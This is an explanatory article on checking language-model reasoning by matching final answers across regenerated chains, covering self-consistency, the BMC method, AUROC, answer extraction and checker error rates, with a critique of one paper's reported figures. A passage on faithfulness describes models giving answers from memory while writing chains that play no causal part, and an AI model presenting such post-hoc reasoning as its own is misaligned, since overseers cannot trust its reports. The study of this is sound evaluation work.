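# Matching final answers to check generated reasoning: what agreement measures and what it misses

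## What is being compared when two final answers are matched?

Final-answer match is an automatic check on language models' answers to questions with a short, definite solution, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The model first writes a chain of reasoning, the intermediate steps before its final answer. Software then hides or cuts off part of this chain, and the model fills the gap, producing a second chain and a second answer. The check records a 1 if the two answers are equivalent and a 0 otherwise. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (Ruan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defined the score under this name, as one of six parts of a larger measure of consistency. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) used much the same comparison on more conventional models and called it prefix consistency.

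The score does not use the correct answer. A score of 1 means that two outputs of the same model agree. Anything else it may indicate depends on facts about models that researchers have to measure separately.

### How a model produces a chain and an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, write this as a draw in two stages: the model generates the chain one token at a time, each conditioned on the question and on all the chain tokens before it, and only then draws the answer, conditioned on the question and the whole chain. (Ruan and colleagues studied diffusion language models,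 which fill in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.)

Because each token is a random draw, the same question yields different chains on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher ones it picks less probable tokens more often. One unusual token early on can change the rest of the chain, since every later token depends on it. Bachmann and colleagues drew 128 continuations from the same starting point at a temperature of 0.6, and on difficult competition problems some attempts reached the right answer while many did not.

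A program still has to find the answer in the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted their models to end with "The answer is". For arithmetic, their parser took the first number after that phrase. Ruan and colleagues look first for explicit tags, then for a concluding phrase, and use the last number in the text only if both are missing.

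The next step is to decide whether the answers are equivalent, since 18, 18.0 and "18 dollars" should count as one answer. Some contests have whole-number answers that a program can compare exactly. Elsewhere, a language model usually judges equivalence, and models don't always agree. When Iwase and colleagues replaced each model's own equivalence judgments with those of a stronger model, fewer than 4 percent of the correct-or-wrong labels changed on two mathematics contests, but roughly 9 to 17 percent changed on a set of olympiad-level science problems. The stronger model mostly recognized more answers as equivalent, so some recorded mismatches are probably differences in notation.

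### Three comparisons

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, includes one about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? Nine eggs remain, so the reference answer (the known correct answer) is $18. Suppose a model's solution leaves out the eggs used for baking, calculates 16 − 3 = 13 and 13 × 2 = 26, and gives $26 as the answer.

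**Accuracy** compares an answer with the reference answer. Here the chain's answer is 26 and the reference answer is 18, so the chain scores 0. The average score over many attempts estimates the probability that a single attempt is right, which Iwase and colleagues, like much of the field, call Pass@1.

**Self-consistency** compares an answer with others sampled independently from the question alone. Wang and colleagues at Google Research proposed it in 2022 as a replacement for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and returned the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning itself. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Google's large PaLM-540B model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model assigned to its chain gave about the same accuracy, 74.1 percent.

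The vote assumes that a hard problem tends to have several routes to its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same intuition. The gains from voting support it on average. But when a wrong answer is the most frequent one, the vote returns it, and more samples only make that result more certain. Suppose ten fresh samples for the egg problem give 18 six times, 26 three times and 20 once. The vote returns 18, which has a share of 0.6, while 26 has a share of 0.3. Ruan and colleagues used the winner's share as a confidence score, which served as a baseline for their own measure.

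**Final-answer match** compares the original chain's answer with the answer the model reaches when it rebuilds the chain from part of the original. Iwase and colleagues keep the first three quarters of the tokens and have the model rewrite the rest. If the kept part of Janet's chain includes the line about 13 eggs, the model may well multiply by 2 again and get 26, which scores 1. An answer can therefore be reproduced even if it is wrong and was outvoted.

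The two checks that need no reference answer therefore estimate different probabilities. Self-consistency uses fresh samples to estimate how often the model gives an answer when it has only the question, while the method of Iwase and colleagues estimates how often it gives that answer when it also has part of a reasoning chain that already led there. Their method needs access to that chain, whereas self-consistency needs only final answers. Iwase and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out using their method on the many commercial models that hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

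Researchers use the term "self-consistent" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, applies the term to much more than majority voting, including tests of whether a model's behavior on altered questions fits the reasons it gave. A claim that a model is "self-consistent" can therefore refer to any of several experiments.

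People want a check that needs no reference answer because reference answers exist mainly for benchmark questions, and someone who asks a model a new question has nothing to compare the output with. The usual substitutes take a lot of human labor or computation. Ruan and colleagues point out that graders that judge individual steps depend on human annotation, and that self-consistency requires many full-length generations.

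### Stability, correctness, validity and faithfulness

**Answer stability** is the probability that regeneration gives the original final answer again. Bachmann and colleagues use a related measure, the potential of a partial chain, which is the probability that the model reaches the reference answer if it continues from that point. Answer stability is the same measure with the original answer in place of the reference answer, so the two are equal for a chain that ended correctly. For the chain that ended in 26, a continuation cannot give both 26 and the reference answer, 18. If that chain's stability is 0.9, its potential is therefore at most 0.1.

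A final-answer match samples answer stability only once, so a chain with a stability of 0.6 scores 0 in four runs out of ten on average. Stability also depends on the model, the temperature and the part of the chain that the software keeps.

**Path stability** is the degree to which regeneration gives the same intermediate claims and steps. An original chain might read 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18. A reconstructed chain might price all the eggs first and read 16 × 2 = 32, then 3 + 4 = 7, then 7 × 2 = 14, then 32 − 14 = 18. Alongside the final-answer match, Ruan and colleagues use measures such as number retention, which is the share of the numbers in the original chain that reappear in the reconstructed one. The original contains seven numbers, counting repeats, and all but the two 9s reappear. Number retention is therefore 5/7, or about 0.71, although the final-answer match is 1. Both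 routes are sound here, so a change of path doesn't by itself indicate an error.

**Correctness** is a property of the final answer alone, which is correct if it equals the reference answer. **Validity** is a property of the chain, whose steps must be sound and establish its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives two requirements for this, that each step be correct under the rules of the subject and that the steps be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Some authors make finer distinctions. Suppose a chain misstates the question by saying that Janet eats 5 eggs, then does all the arithmetic correctly. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, would class this as a failure of groundedness. Such a chain is also invalid in the broad sense used here, because it does not establish the answer to the question asked.

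A valid chain has a correct answer, provided the reference answer is right, but a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid chain. In the egg problem, for example, a model could add the 16 eggs to the 2 dollars and get 18, which is the correct answer, even though adding eggs to dollars makes no sense. This is a flawed-but-correct solution, meaning one with a correct final answer but invalid or insufficient reasoning. Many papers call it a false positive.

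Bachmann and colleagues found a less clear-cut example in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that worked at length on a contest problem and then gave the correct answer, 80. Nothing in its chain supported that answer, and the chain included a statement to that effect. The potential stayed low through nearly the whole chain, so most continuations from the same text ended in some other answer. That solution was correct, invalid and unstable. The 16 + 2 chain could easily be correct, invalid and stable, because only a simple addition remains once the model has written "16 + 2 =".

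**Faithfulness** is the degree to which the written steps reflect what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt into the chain and from the chain into the answer, and as unfaithful when there is also a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. GSM8K has been public for years, so a model may have seen the egg question and its solution in training. If it produces 18 from memory and the steps play no part, the textbook chain (16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18) is correct and valid but unfaithful. The 16 + 2 chain is faithful if the model did add those two numbers to get its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains, instructs graders that a chain with errors can be a true record of flawed reasoning and that a chain without errors can lack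 any causal link to the answer.

Reading the chain is not enough to tell which case applies. For this reason, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts two definitions of faithfulness. Under the weaker one, a chain is faithful if its steps and solution agree with the true ones, and a justification added after the fact can meet that standard. The stronger one requires an intervention, such as changing "9 eggs" to "10 eggs" in the chain and letting the model finish. A model that relies on the written step then answers 20, while a model that ignores it still answers 18. Checking whether the answer is correct does not replace this test. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and answer correctness across the datasets and models it covered.

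### How researchers grade a score: AUROC

To find out whether a score such as final-answer match tells correct answers from wrong ones, researchers try it on questions whose reference answers they have, and commonly report an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case, here a chain with a correct answer, above a random negative case, here a chain with a wrong one. A tie counts as one half. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, states the rule as a formula:

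AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

Ties strongly affect AUROC when a score can only be 0 or 1. Suppose three of four chains with correct answers score 1 for a match, as does one of two chains with wrong answers. Of the 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong chain, the correct chain scores higher in three, the wrong chain scores higher in one, and four are ties (three at 1 and one at 0). Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (3 + ½ · 4) / 8 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

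For a single 0-or-1 score, AUROC can be calculated directly from reproduction rates, where a group's reproduction rate is the share of its chains whose original answer reappears on regeneration. AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the rate for correct chains and the rate for wrong ones. In the example above, those rates are 0.75 and 0.5, so AUROC is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. A model that reproduced every answer, right or wrong, would have perfect answer stability but an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

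AUROC doesn't measure the chance that a matched answer is correct, because that chance also depends on how many of the chains are wrong. In the example, three of the four matched answers are correct, or 75 percent. If the question were harder, with twenty wrong chains instead of two and ten of them matching, the reproduction rates would be the same and AUROC would still be 0.625, but only 3 of the 13 matched answers would be correct, about 23 percent.

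It also matters which chains go into the pairs. Iwase and colleagues compare only chains that answer the same question and then average over questions. Pooling chains from all questions mixes a score's ability to separate right from wrong attempts at one question with its ability to separate easy questions from hard ones. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones can look impressive in the pooled figure and still be useless for choosing among several answers to the same question.

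Ruan and colleagues used AUROC to test whether the kept fragment of the chain contributes anything. On GSM8K, their composite score, which includes final-answer match, reached about 0.889 when they masked 90 percent of the tokens, but only 0.712 when they masked all of them and the model had to start over. This is fair evidence that rebuilding a chain from a fragment differs from simply asking again. However, their reconstructions take 16 passes, against 1,024 in their example of a full generation, so some of the drop may come from the model having so few passes to write a new chain.

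## How is the check computed?

The six-part measure that includes final-answer match is Bidirectional Manifold Consistency (BMC), which Ruan and colleagues designed for masked diffusion language models. BMC masks most of a finished solution, has the same model fill the gaps, and scores how closely the result resembles the original.

### Masking and rebuilding a chain

A masked diffusion model starts from a fixed-length window in which every position holds a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. *Prefix-Denoising Consistency* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model fills this window over repeated passes. In each pass, the model predicts a token for every masked position at once. The software keeps some of these predictions, often the ones the model is most confident about, and leaves the rest masked for the next pass. The text doesn't have to fill in from left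 to right, so the final answer may be in place before the steps that lead to it.

These models learn by restoring tokens that the training software has hidden at random. A finished solution with random gaps is therefore a familiar kind of input for them. (A model that writes from left to right normally has to continue from an opening fragment instead.) BMC uses this ability in five steps:

1. The model writes a complete solution, x₀, to a question.
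2. Software masks each token of x₀ independently with probability 0.9, so that about a tenth of the text survives, scattered at random.
3. The model fills the masked positions in 16 passes. The result is the reconstructed chain, x̂₀.
4. An extraction program, E, finds the final answer in each of the two texts.
5. A comparison gives the score, s_ans = I(E(x₀) ≡ E(x̂₀)). The symbol I stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and ≡ means "is equivalent to".

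In a solution of 200 tokens, about 20 remain and 180 need to be filled in, or roughly 11 per pass. Predictions within one pass do not depend on one another, so if two factors and their product are all predicted in the same pass, nothing in that pass makes them agree.

The check takes little compute because each reconstruction needs only 16 passes. By default, Ruan and colleagues rebuild each solution four times, so the total, including the original generation, is 1,024 + 4 × 16 = 1,088 passes. Self-consistency with ten samples would take 10,240. On GSM8K, repeating the reconstruction raised the AUROC of the complete BMC score considerably, from 0.784 with one reconstruction to 0.889 with four and 0.905 with eight. Increasing the passes per reconstruction from 16 to 128 helped much less, raising AUROC from 0.873 to 0.879.

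### The six scores

Ruan and colleagues also ran an ablation on GSM8K to see what each part of the method contributes. The table gives the AUROC of each score on its own.

| Score | What it measures | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | Whether the two final answers are equivalent | 0.819 |
| Number retention | Share of the original's numbers that reappear | 0.796 |
| Intrinsic confidence | Average probability of the model's top choice at masked positions | 0.699 |
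| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning, according to a separate sentence-comparison model | 0.659 |
| Token accuracy | Share of masked tokens that come back exactly | 0.640 |
| Character similarity | Closeness in spelling, based on the number of single-character edits | 0.638 |

The match does best of the six, and the other five add almost nothing to it at equal weights, giving a composite AUROC of 0.821. The composite reaches 0.880 only with tuned weights. Tuning the weights to separate right answers from wrong ones requires questions with reference answers, so the tuned version depends on such answers once, before anyone uses it. Differences of a hundredth or two mean little here, because Ruan and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.873, 0.880, 0.889 and 0.893 for the composite on GSM8K at what appear to be the same default settings.

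The meaning of these numbers depends on which cases count as positive. Correct solutions seem to be the positives, even though Ruan and colleagues call the task "error diagnosis". In their appendix, they choose a threshold for accepting solutions based on precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall, the share of correct solutions that are accepted. Correct solutions average about 0.85 on the composite and incorrect ones about 0.60.

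A second measure in the same experiments supports this reading. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, comes out close to the share of positive cases when a score ranks cases at random. LLaDA, one of the two models in the main experiments, answered 70.5 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly, and 24.4 percent of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. When Ruan and colleagues asked LLaDA to rate its own answers, the ratings were barely better than random, and their AUPRs were 0.737 and 0.266. Those values are near the shares of correct answers and far from the shares of wrong ones. (The other model, Dream, fits less well on GSM8K, where the same baseline has an AUPR of 0.401 despite an accuracy of 72 percent.)

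The positive label is a correct final answer, so a solution with flawed reasoning but a correct answer counts as a positive case. A score that detects the flaw and rates the solution low gets a lower AUROC, just as it would for rating a sound solution low. The ablation therefore can't show whether any of the six scores detects flawed reasoning.

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that matching final answers alone cannot detect incorrect reasoning that leads to a correct answer. They show four such solutions with composite scores below 0.6. But they define "spurious success" as a correct answer with a score below the threshold, which excludes flawed solutions with correct answers and high scores. The four examples therefore don't show how often the composite misses a flawed solution.

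### The 13.6-point figure

In the appendix, Ruan and colleagues write that removing final-answer match from the composite lowers AUROC by 13.6 percentage points, more than removing any other score. They later report the drop as 0.889 to 0.753. However, the ablation has no entry for the composite with only the match removed. Its 0.753 entry is for a composite of token accuracy, semantic similarity, intrinsic confidence and number retention, which lacks character similarity as well as the match.

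The same passage gives three more results for removing scores, and each of them also equals a number that the ablation lists for something else:

- 0.821, supposedly the result without number retention, is the AUROC of the equally weighted composite with all six scores.
- 0.850, supposedly the result without semantic similarity, is the AUPR of the four-score composite.
- 0.880, supposedly the result without character similarity and intrinsic confidence, is the AUROC of the tuned composite.

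Four such coincidences are unlikely, so the 13.6 points probably don't measure the effect of removing only the match. A more cautious estimate compares the four-score composite, at 0.753, with the equally weighted six-score composite, at 0.821. The match and character similarity together then add 6.8 points, assuming the smaller composite also uses equal weights. The claim that the match is the most useful single score is based on the separate AUROCs in the table, so this problem doesn't affect it.

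### What the theory covers

Ruan and colleagues support BMC with four propositions. Three concern likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a text. The first shows that, under one way of measuring the difference between original and reconstruction, the BMC score is equivalent to a common training objective for diffusion models, which stands in for likelihood. The other two extend this argument to critical tokens, such as the final answer, and to paraphrases. None of the three is about truth, and a model can assign a high probability to a false statement. Cross-entropy, the score that follows most directly from the likelihood argument, had the lowest AUROC in the ablation, 0.576, and Ruan and colleagues left it out of the composite.

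The remaining one, Proposition 3.5, is the one that connects reconstruction with validity:

‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ ‖z₀ − T(z₀)‖ / (1 − κ)

Here z₀ is the generated solution, represented as a point, and z* is the nearest valid solution. T(z₀) is the average result of masking and rebuilding z₀. The distance between z₀ and T(z₀) is the reconstruction residual, which researchers can estimate without a reference answer. The proposition assumes that T is a contraction near valid solutions, meaning that applying T to any two points in that region reduces the distance between them to at most κ times what it was, where κ is less than 1. It also assumes that T leaves valid solutions unchanged.

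The distance from z₀ to z* is at most the residual plus the distance from T(z₀) to z*. Because T is a contraction that leaves z* fixed, that last distance is at most κ times the distance from z₀ to z*. Subtracting this term from both sides and dividing by 1 − κ gives the bound.

As a one-dimensional example, let T(z) = 0.5z + 9, which leaves 18 in place and halves all distances, so κ is 0.5. T maps 26 to 22, so the residual is 4. By the bound, the valid point is at most 4 / (1 − 0.5) = 8 away from 26, and the actual distance from 26 to 18 is 8.

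If the model rebuilds a wrong solution exactly, the residual is 0, and the bound would put the solution at distance 0 from a valid one, which would make it valid too. This contradiction arises because the contraction assumption fails. T leaves both the wrong solution and the valid one unchanged, so the distance between them doesn't shrink, and no region that contains both can satisfy the assumption. The proposition therefore covers only solutions that are already close enough to a valid one, and the residual does not show whether a given solution is that close.

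The definition of valid solutions in the appendix's full proof obscures this difficulty. Ruan and colleagues define them as all the points that T leaves unchanged, and assume that correct chains are among them. But a wrong solution that T leaves unchanged also counts as valid, so the proposition bounds the distance to the nearest stable text, whether that text is right or wrong. Ruan and colleagues do note at the start of the appendix that the propositions provide motivation and geometric intuition, without strict guarantees for real models.

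They also looked for stable errors in data. Of 8,000 GSM8K solutions, only 18 fell into what they call the stable hallucination zone. Solutions in this zone have many close neighbors, as judged by their six scores, but those scores average below 0.5. A wrong solution that the model reliably rebuilds would have a high average and fall outside the zone, so the low count is not evidence that such solutions are rare.

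One of the paper's worked examples also fits poorly with the idea that rebuilding moves an error toward a valid solution. For a problem whose answer is $310, the model (either LLaDA or Dream) gave $268 and the reconstruction gave $278. The mismatch was a useful warning, even though the reconstructed answer was also wrong.

### When the answer survives the mask

Random masking can leave the final answer visible, and the model can then copy it without redoing any of the reasoning. Suppose a solution states its answer twice, each time as a single token. Each copy stays visible with probability 0.1, so the mask hides both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and at least one stays visible 19 percent of the time. With three copies, the figure is 27 percent. Over four reconstructions with a fresh mask each time, an answer that appears twice stays visible in at least one of them with probability 1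 − 0.81⁴, or about 57 percent.

Ruan and colleagues describe no step that prevents copies of the final answer from surviving the random mask, and their masking formula treats all tokens alike. A surviving copy doesn't count toward token accuracy or intrinsic confidence, which cover only the masked positions, but it can raise final-answer match, which uses the whole text. Masking every copy of the final answer before applying the random mask would prevent this, although surviving intermediate results could still reveal much of the answer.

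This leak makes answers look more stable than they are. For example, a model might reproduce a chain's answer half the time if the mask always hid it. If the model always copies a visible answer, the leak raises that rate to 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5, or about 60 percent. The leak affects both right and wrong answers, so the gap between their reproduction rates shrinks to 81 percent of its former size, which should lower AUROC.

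Masking everything would also remove the leak, but it removes the rest of the original chain too, and AUROC fell to 0.712, as described earlier. Ruan and colleagues explain this drop by the loss of "geometric anchors", the surviving tokens that tie the reconstruction to the original path, which leaves the model to invent content without grounding. They think the task is too easy at lower masking ratios, where AUROC was 0.672 at 30 percent masking and 0.712 at 50 percent, compared with 0.794 at 70 percent. The explanation is plausible, though the small number of passes could also have caused the drop at full masking. AUROC was 0.598 even with no masking, when there was nothing to rebuild, so some of the composite's ability to detect errors must come from something other than rebuilding.

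### Finding the answer in each text

The formula for the match doesn't specify how E finds an answer. Most programs apply a series of rules, from strict to loose, and stop at the first that works. For multiple-choice questions, Ruan and colleagues use the same order of rules as for numbers, except that the last rule looks for an isolated letter near the end. The loose rules matter more for some models than for others. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, reports that its strictest rule was enough for over 95 percent of outputs from most models, but only about 70 to 80 percent of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

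A common loose rule for arithmetic takes the last number in the text as the answer. In the egg problem, a chain might end, "She earns $18 a day, and this holds for all 7 days." The rule returns 7. It would wrongly match this chain with a reconstructed chain that gets $26 but ends with the same remark, and wrongly reject one that gets $18 but leaves the remark out. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), which used a rule of this type on GSM8K, accepts both kinds of error on the grounds that they tend to cancel out over a large evaluation. That may be true of average accuracy, but it doesn't help a check that has to judge individual chains, because a false match on one chain doesn't correct a false mismatch on another.

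Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, found two such problems in their own software and corrected them. An early version accepted a short answer if it appeared anywhere in the output, so "5" matched inside "25" and the option "D" matched the first letter of "drastic". Their consistency score, by contrast, was too strict. It compared the full text of repeated runs, so it counted "The answer is 30." as inconsistent with "5 × 6 = 30", and it fell to nearly zero for any model that varied its wording. The corrected version first identifies the type of answer the question calls for. For example, it requires a clear yes or no for binary questions and a letter in a recognizable position for multiple-choice ones.

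Some chains contain no recognizable answer, perhaps because the model ran out of space. Şenol and colleagues score these as incorrect, *ABCD* substitutes a random answer, and *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* labels unreadable multiple-choice answers "invalid". All three methods work for measuring accuracy but can cause errors when two chains are compared. Two chains labeled "invalid" would match under a plain text comparison, and two random letters out of four would match a quarter of the time. Treating a missing answer as a mismatch avoids these false matches but makes a formatting failure look like an unstable answer. Ichihara and colleagues leave missing answers out of their vote, and when they measure how often a wrong answer recurs, they count only chains that originally had an answer. This seems the best of the four approaches if researchers also report how many chains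 they dropped.

### Deciding whether two answers are equivalent

Once the software has two answers, it usually removes characters such as spaces and dollar signs, then checks whether the answers are identical. If they aren't, it may compare them as numbers. Şenol and colleagues allow a difference of 0.001. That correctly equates 1/3 with 0.333, but it would also equate 0.0004 with 0.0009, even though the second is more than twice the first.

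A relative tolerance has the reverse weakness because it grows with the size of the numbers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that allows a difference of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer from 10,000 up. Accepting an answer that is off by one may be harmless when the question is about money or distance, but when the question asks for an exact count, the checker marks a wrong answer as a match.

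Algebraic answers may need a test of symbolic equality, in which a computer algebra program determines whether two expressions always have the same value. Such a test should accept 12/36 as equal to 1/3, but the program must first parse the expressions. The checker with the relative tolerance also had a symbolic stage, yet it returned no verdict on any of 2,062 unreduced answers of this kind. Xin therefore reports missing verdicts separately from rejections. Software that records both as 0 would count a crash as evidence that the model changed its answer.

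Both answers should also be processed in the same way. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends putting the reference answer into the same box markup that models use for their answers, because parsing it directly can change the expression. Final-answer match has an advantage here because both answers come from the same model and usually have a similar format.

### How often checkers are wrong

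Most research on checkers is about comparing a model's answer with a reference answer. Its main motive is training, where a checker's errors become errors in the reward. The results are still informative about final-answer match, which often uses the same software.

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a period or a line break, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of them were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9 percent of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the failures. Xin points out that these percentages don't estimate error rates in normal use, because models don't produce such variants equally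 often. Still, two studies of the same model could report different match rates because of a software setting.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real model outputs, using labels from GPT-4o that agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000. The checkers had a precision above 99 percent, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their average recall was only 86 percent, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Typical errors were failing to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. Recall fell further on harder datasets and with stronger models. *TinyV* (2025) lists even smaller differences that cause rejections, such as a space in "2 x" or a plus sign before the infinity symbol.

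Rules do much worse outside mathematics, where answers may be lists or phrases. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2 percent of 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, while a language model trained for checking accepted 78.7 percent. Rules can also reject correct answers that contain extra words. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates failures to find an answer from failures to match it, and reports that even models that follow the requested format closely score well below their true accuracy, often because of extra words.

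Language models used as checkers recognize more equivalent answers, but they also accept more wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of research on checker errors, concludes that model-based checkers lean toward accepting answers. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. One exception, also a model-based checker, accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones. Huang and colleagues tested a compromise that applies rules first and consults a language model only about answers the rules reject. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98 percent.

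Suppose such errors are equally likely for all chains, and let f be the probability that the checker misses a true match and g the probability that it accepts a false one. An answer that truly recurs with probability r then scores 1 with probability r(1 − f) + (1 − r)g = g + r(1 − f − g). The errors therefore shrink the gap between the reproduction rates of correct and wrong chains to 1 − f − g times its true size. Gupta and Joshi use the same factor to describe how random checker errors weaken a training signal.

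Suppose that correct answers truly recur 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 40 percent. A perfect checker would then give an AUROC of 0.75. With the error rates from that comparison, the AUROC would fall to about 0.72 for the rule-based checker and about 0.63 for the language model. The real loss for the rule-based checker may be smaller, since two outputs of the same model tend to use the same notation. A lenient checker is the greater risk because it misses the changes of answer that the check is meant to detect.

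### Agreement by chance

Two answers can also match without either one having any influence on the other. Suppose a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and someone draws two answers independently. Both are answer i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the probability that they agree is the sum of the squares:

P(agreement) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model guesses blindly on a four-option test, two independent attempts agree 25 percent of the time (4 × 0.25² = 0.25). Any preference among the options raises this rate. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 52 percent. On yes-or-no questions, it can't fall below 50 percent. Questions with open numerical answers have no such minimum, but chance agreement can still be high. If a model answers the egg problem with 18, 26 and 20 at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two independent attempts agree 46 percent of the time.

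The formula gives the average over all original answers. For a particular chain, the baseline is the probability of its own answer. If a chain ended in 26 and 30 percent of fresh attempts give that answer, a reproduction rate of 90 percent after masking would show that the surviving fragment makes 26 much more likely. For an answer with a baseline of 88 percent, the same rate would show almost nothing about the fragment.

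Low temperatures raise the baseline for chance agreement. Ichihara and colleagues note that developers usually run diffusion models at low temperature for accuracy, which can make repeated samples nearly identical. If one answer has a probability of 0.95, chance agreement is at least 0.90, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Researchers can estimate chance agreement by running a model several times on the same question and counting the pairs of runs that agree. The consistency score of Şenol and colleagues uses three runs, which form three pairs. Answers of 18, 18 and 26 score 1/3 because only one pair agrees. The score can also reveal problems with extracting answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B had an average score of 0.287. Şenol and colleagues attribute this to the model often switching between yes and no. But some responses must have had no usable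 yes or no, because three yes-or-no answers always include at least one matching pair and so score at least 1/3.

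## Does a match show that the reasoning is stable?

A match shows that the model reached its original answer one more time, which is weak evidence about how often it would do so. Suppose half of a model's chains have an answer stability of 0.95 and the other half 0.6. One match would raise the probability that a chain is in the more stable half from 50 percent to only about 61 percent.

### How many draws it takes

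The share of matches across N regenerations of the chain estimates its stability, s. The standard error of this estimate, which is how far it typically falls from the true value, is √(s(1 − s)/N). For a chain with a stability of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten tries, so either four or eight matches would be unsurprising. With four tries, the default of Ruan and colleagues, it is about 0.24. Even ten matches out of ten leave some doubt, since a chain with a stability of 0.74 produces that result about 5 percent of the time.

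Şenol and colleagues chose three runs per question because two runs form only one pair, which can't show whether a model changes its answer occasionally or always. They consider three runs enough to detect large instability but not to estimate consistency precisely.

Testing many chains once each gives a precise average but doesn't show how stability varies among them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 chains match. Every chain might have a 0.6 chance of matching, or 600 chains might always match and 400 never. Regenerating each chain a second time would distinguish these cases. About 36 percent of the chains would match both times if each had a 0.6 chance (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60 percent if 600 always matched.

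### The estimator stable_N

Bachmann and colleagues define an estimator for models that write from left to right:

stable_N(c<ₜ; x, y) = (1/N) · [I(y₁ = y) + I(y₂ = y) + … + I(y_N = y)]

Here x is the question, c<ₜ is the part of the chain before token t, and y is the original chain's answer. The model continues from c<ₜ N times and gives the answers y₁ to y_N. The symbol I means the same as in the formula for final-answer match. If 96 of 128 continuations from a point in the flawed egg chain end in 26, the chain's estimated stability at that point is 0.75.

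Calculating this at successive points gives a curve that shows how early the answer settles. Bachmann and colleagues found that correct answers are not always more stable than wrong ones. A model can settle on a wrong answer early and keep returning to it. They plot curves for two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, each on one question from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and the curves for correct and wrong answers look similar in both cases. These two examples show that a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one, but measuring how often this happens requires reproduction rates over many questions.

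Computing a curve with 15 points and 128 continuations per point takes about as many tokens as generating 960 full solutions, by the formula that Bachmann and colleagues give for the closely related potential. A single regeneration takes at most as many tokens as one full solution.

### How much of the chain the software keeps

If the software keeps none of the chain, the model solves the problem from scratch, and stability is the share of attempts that give the original answer. If it keeps everything up to and including the final answer, stability is 1, or very close to it. A chain's stability therefore depends on where it is cut, and a match rate means little unless researchers also report that point.

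Between these extremes, stability rises on average as the software keeps more of the chain. Bachmann and colleagues proved a version of this for chains that end correctly, showing that their average potential never falls as the kept part grows. The proof uses only the fact that all these chains reached the same answer, so it also applies to chains that reached a particular wrong answer, with stability in place of potential.

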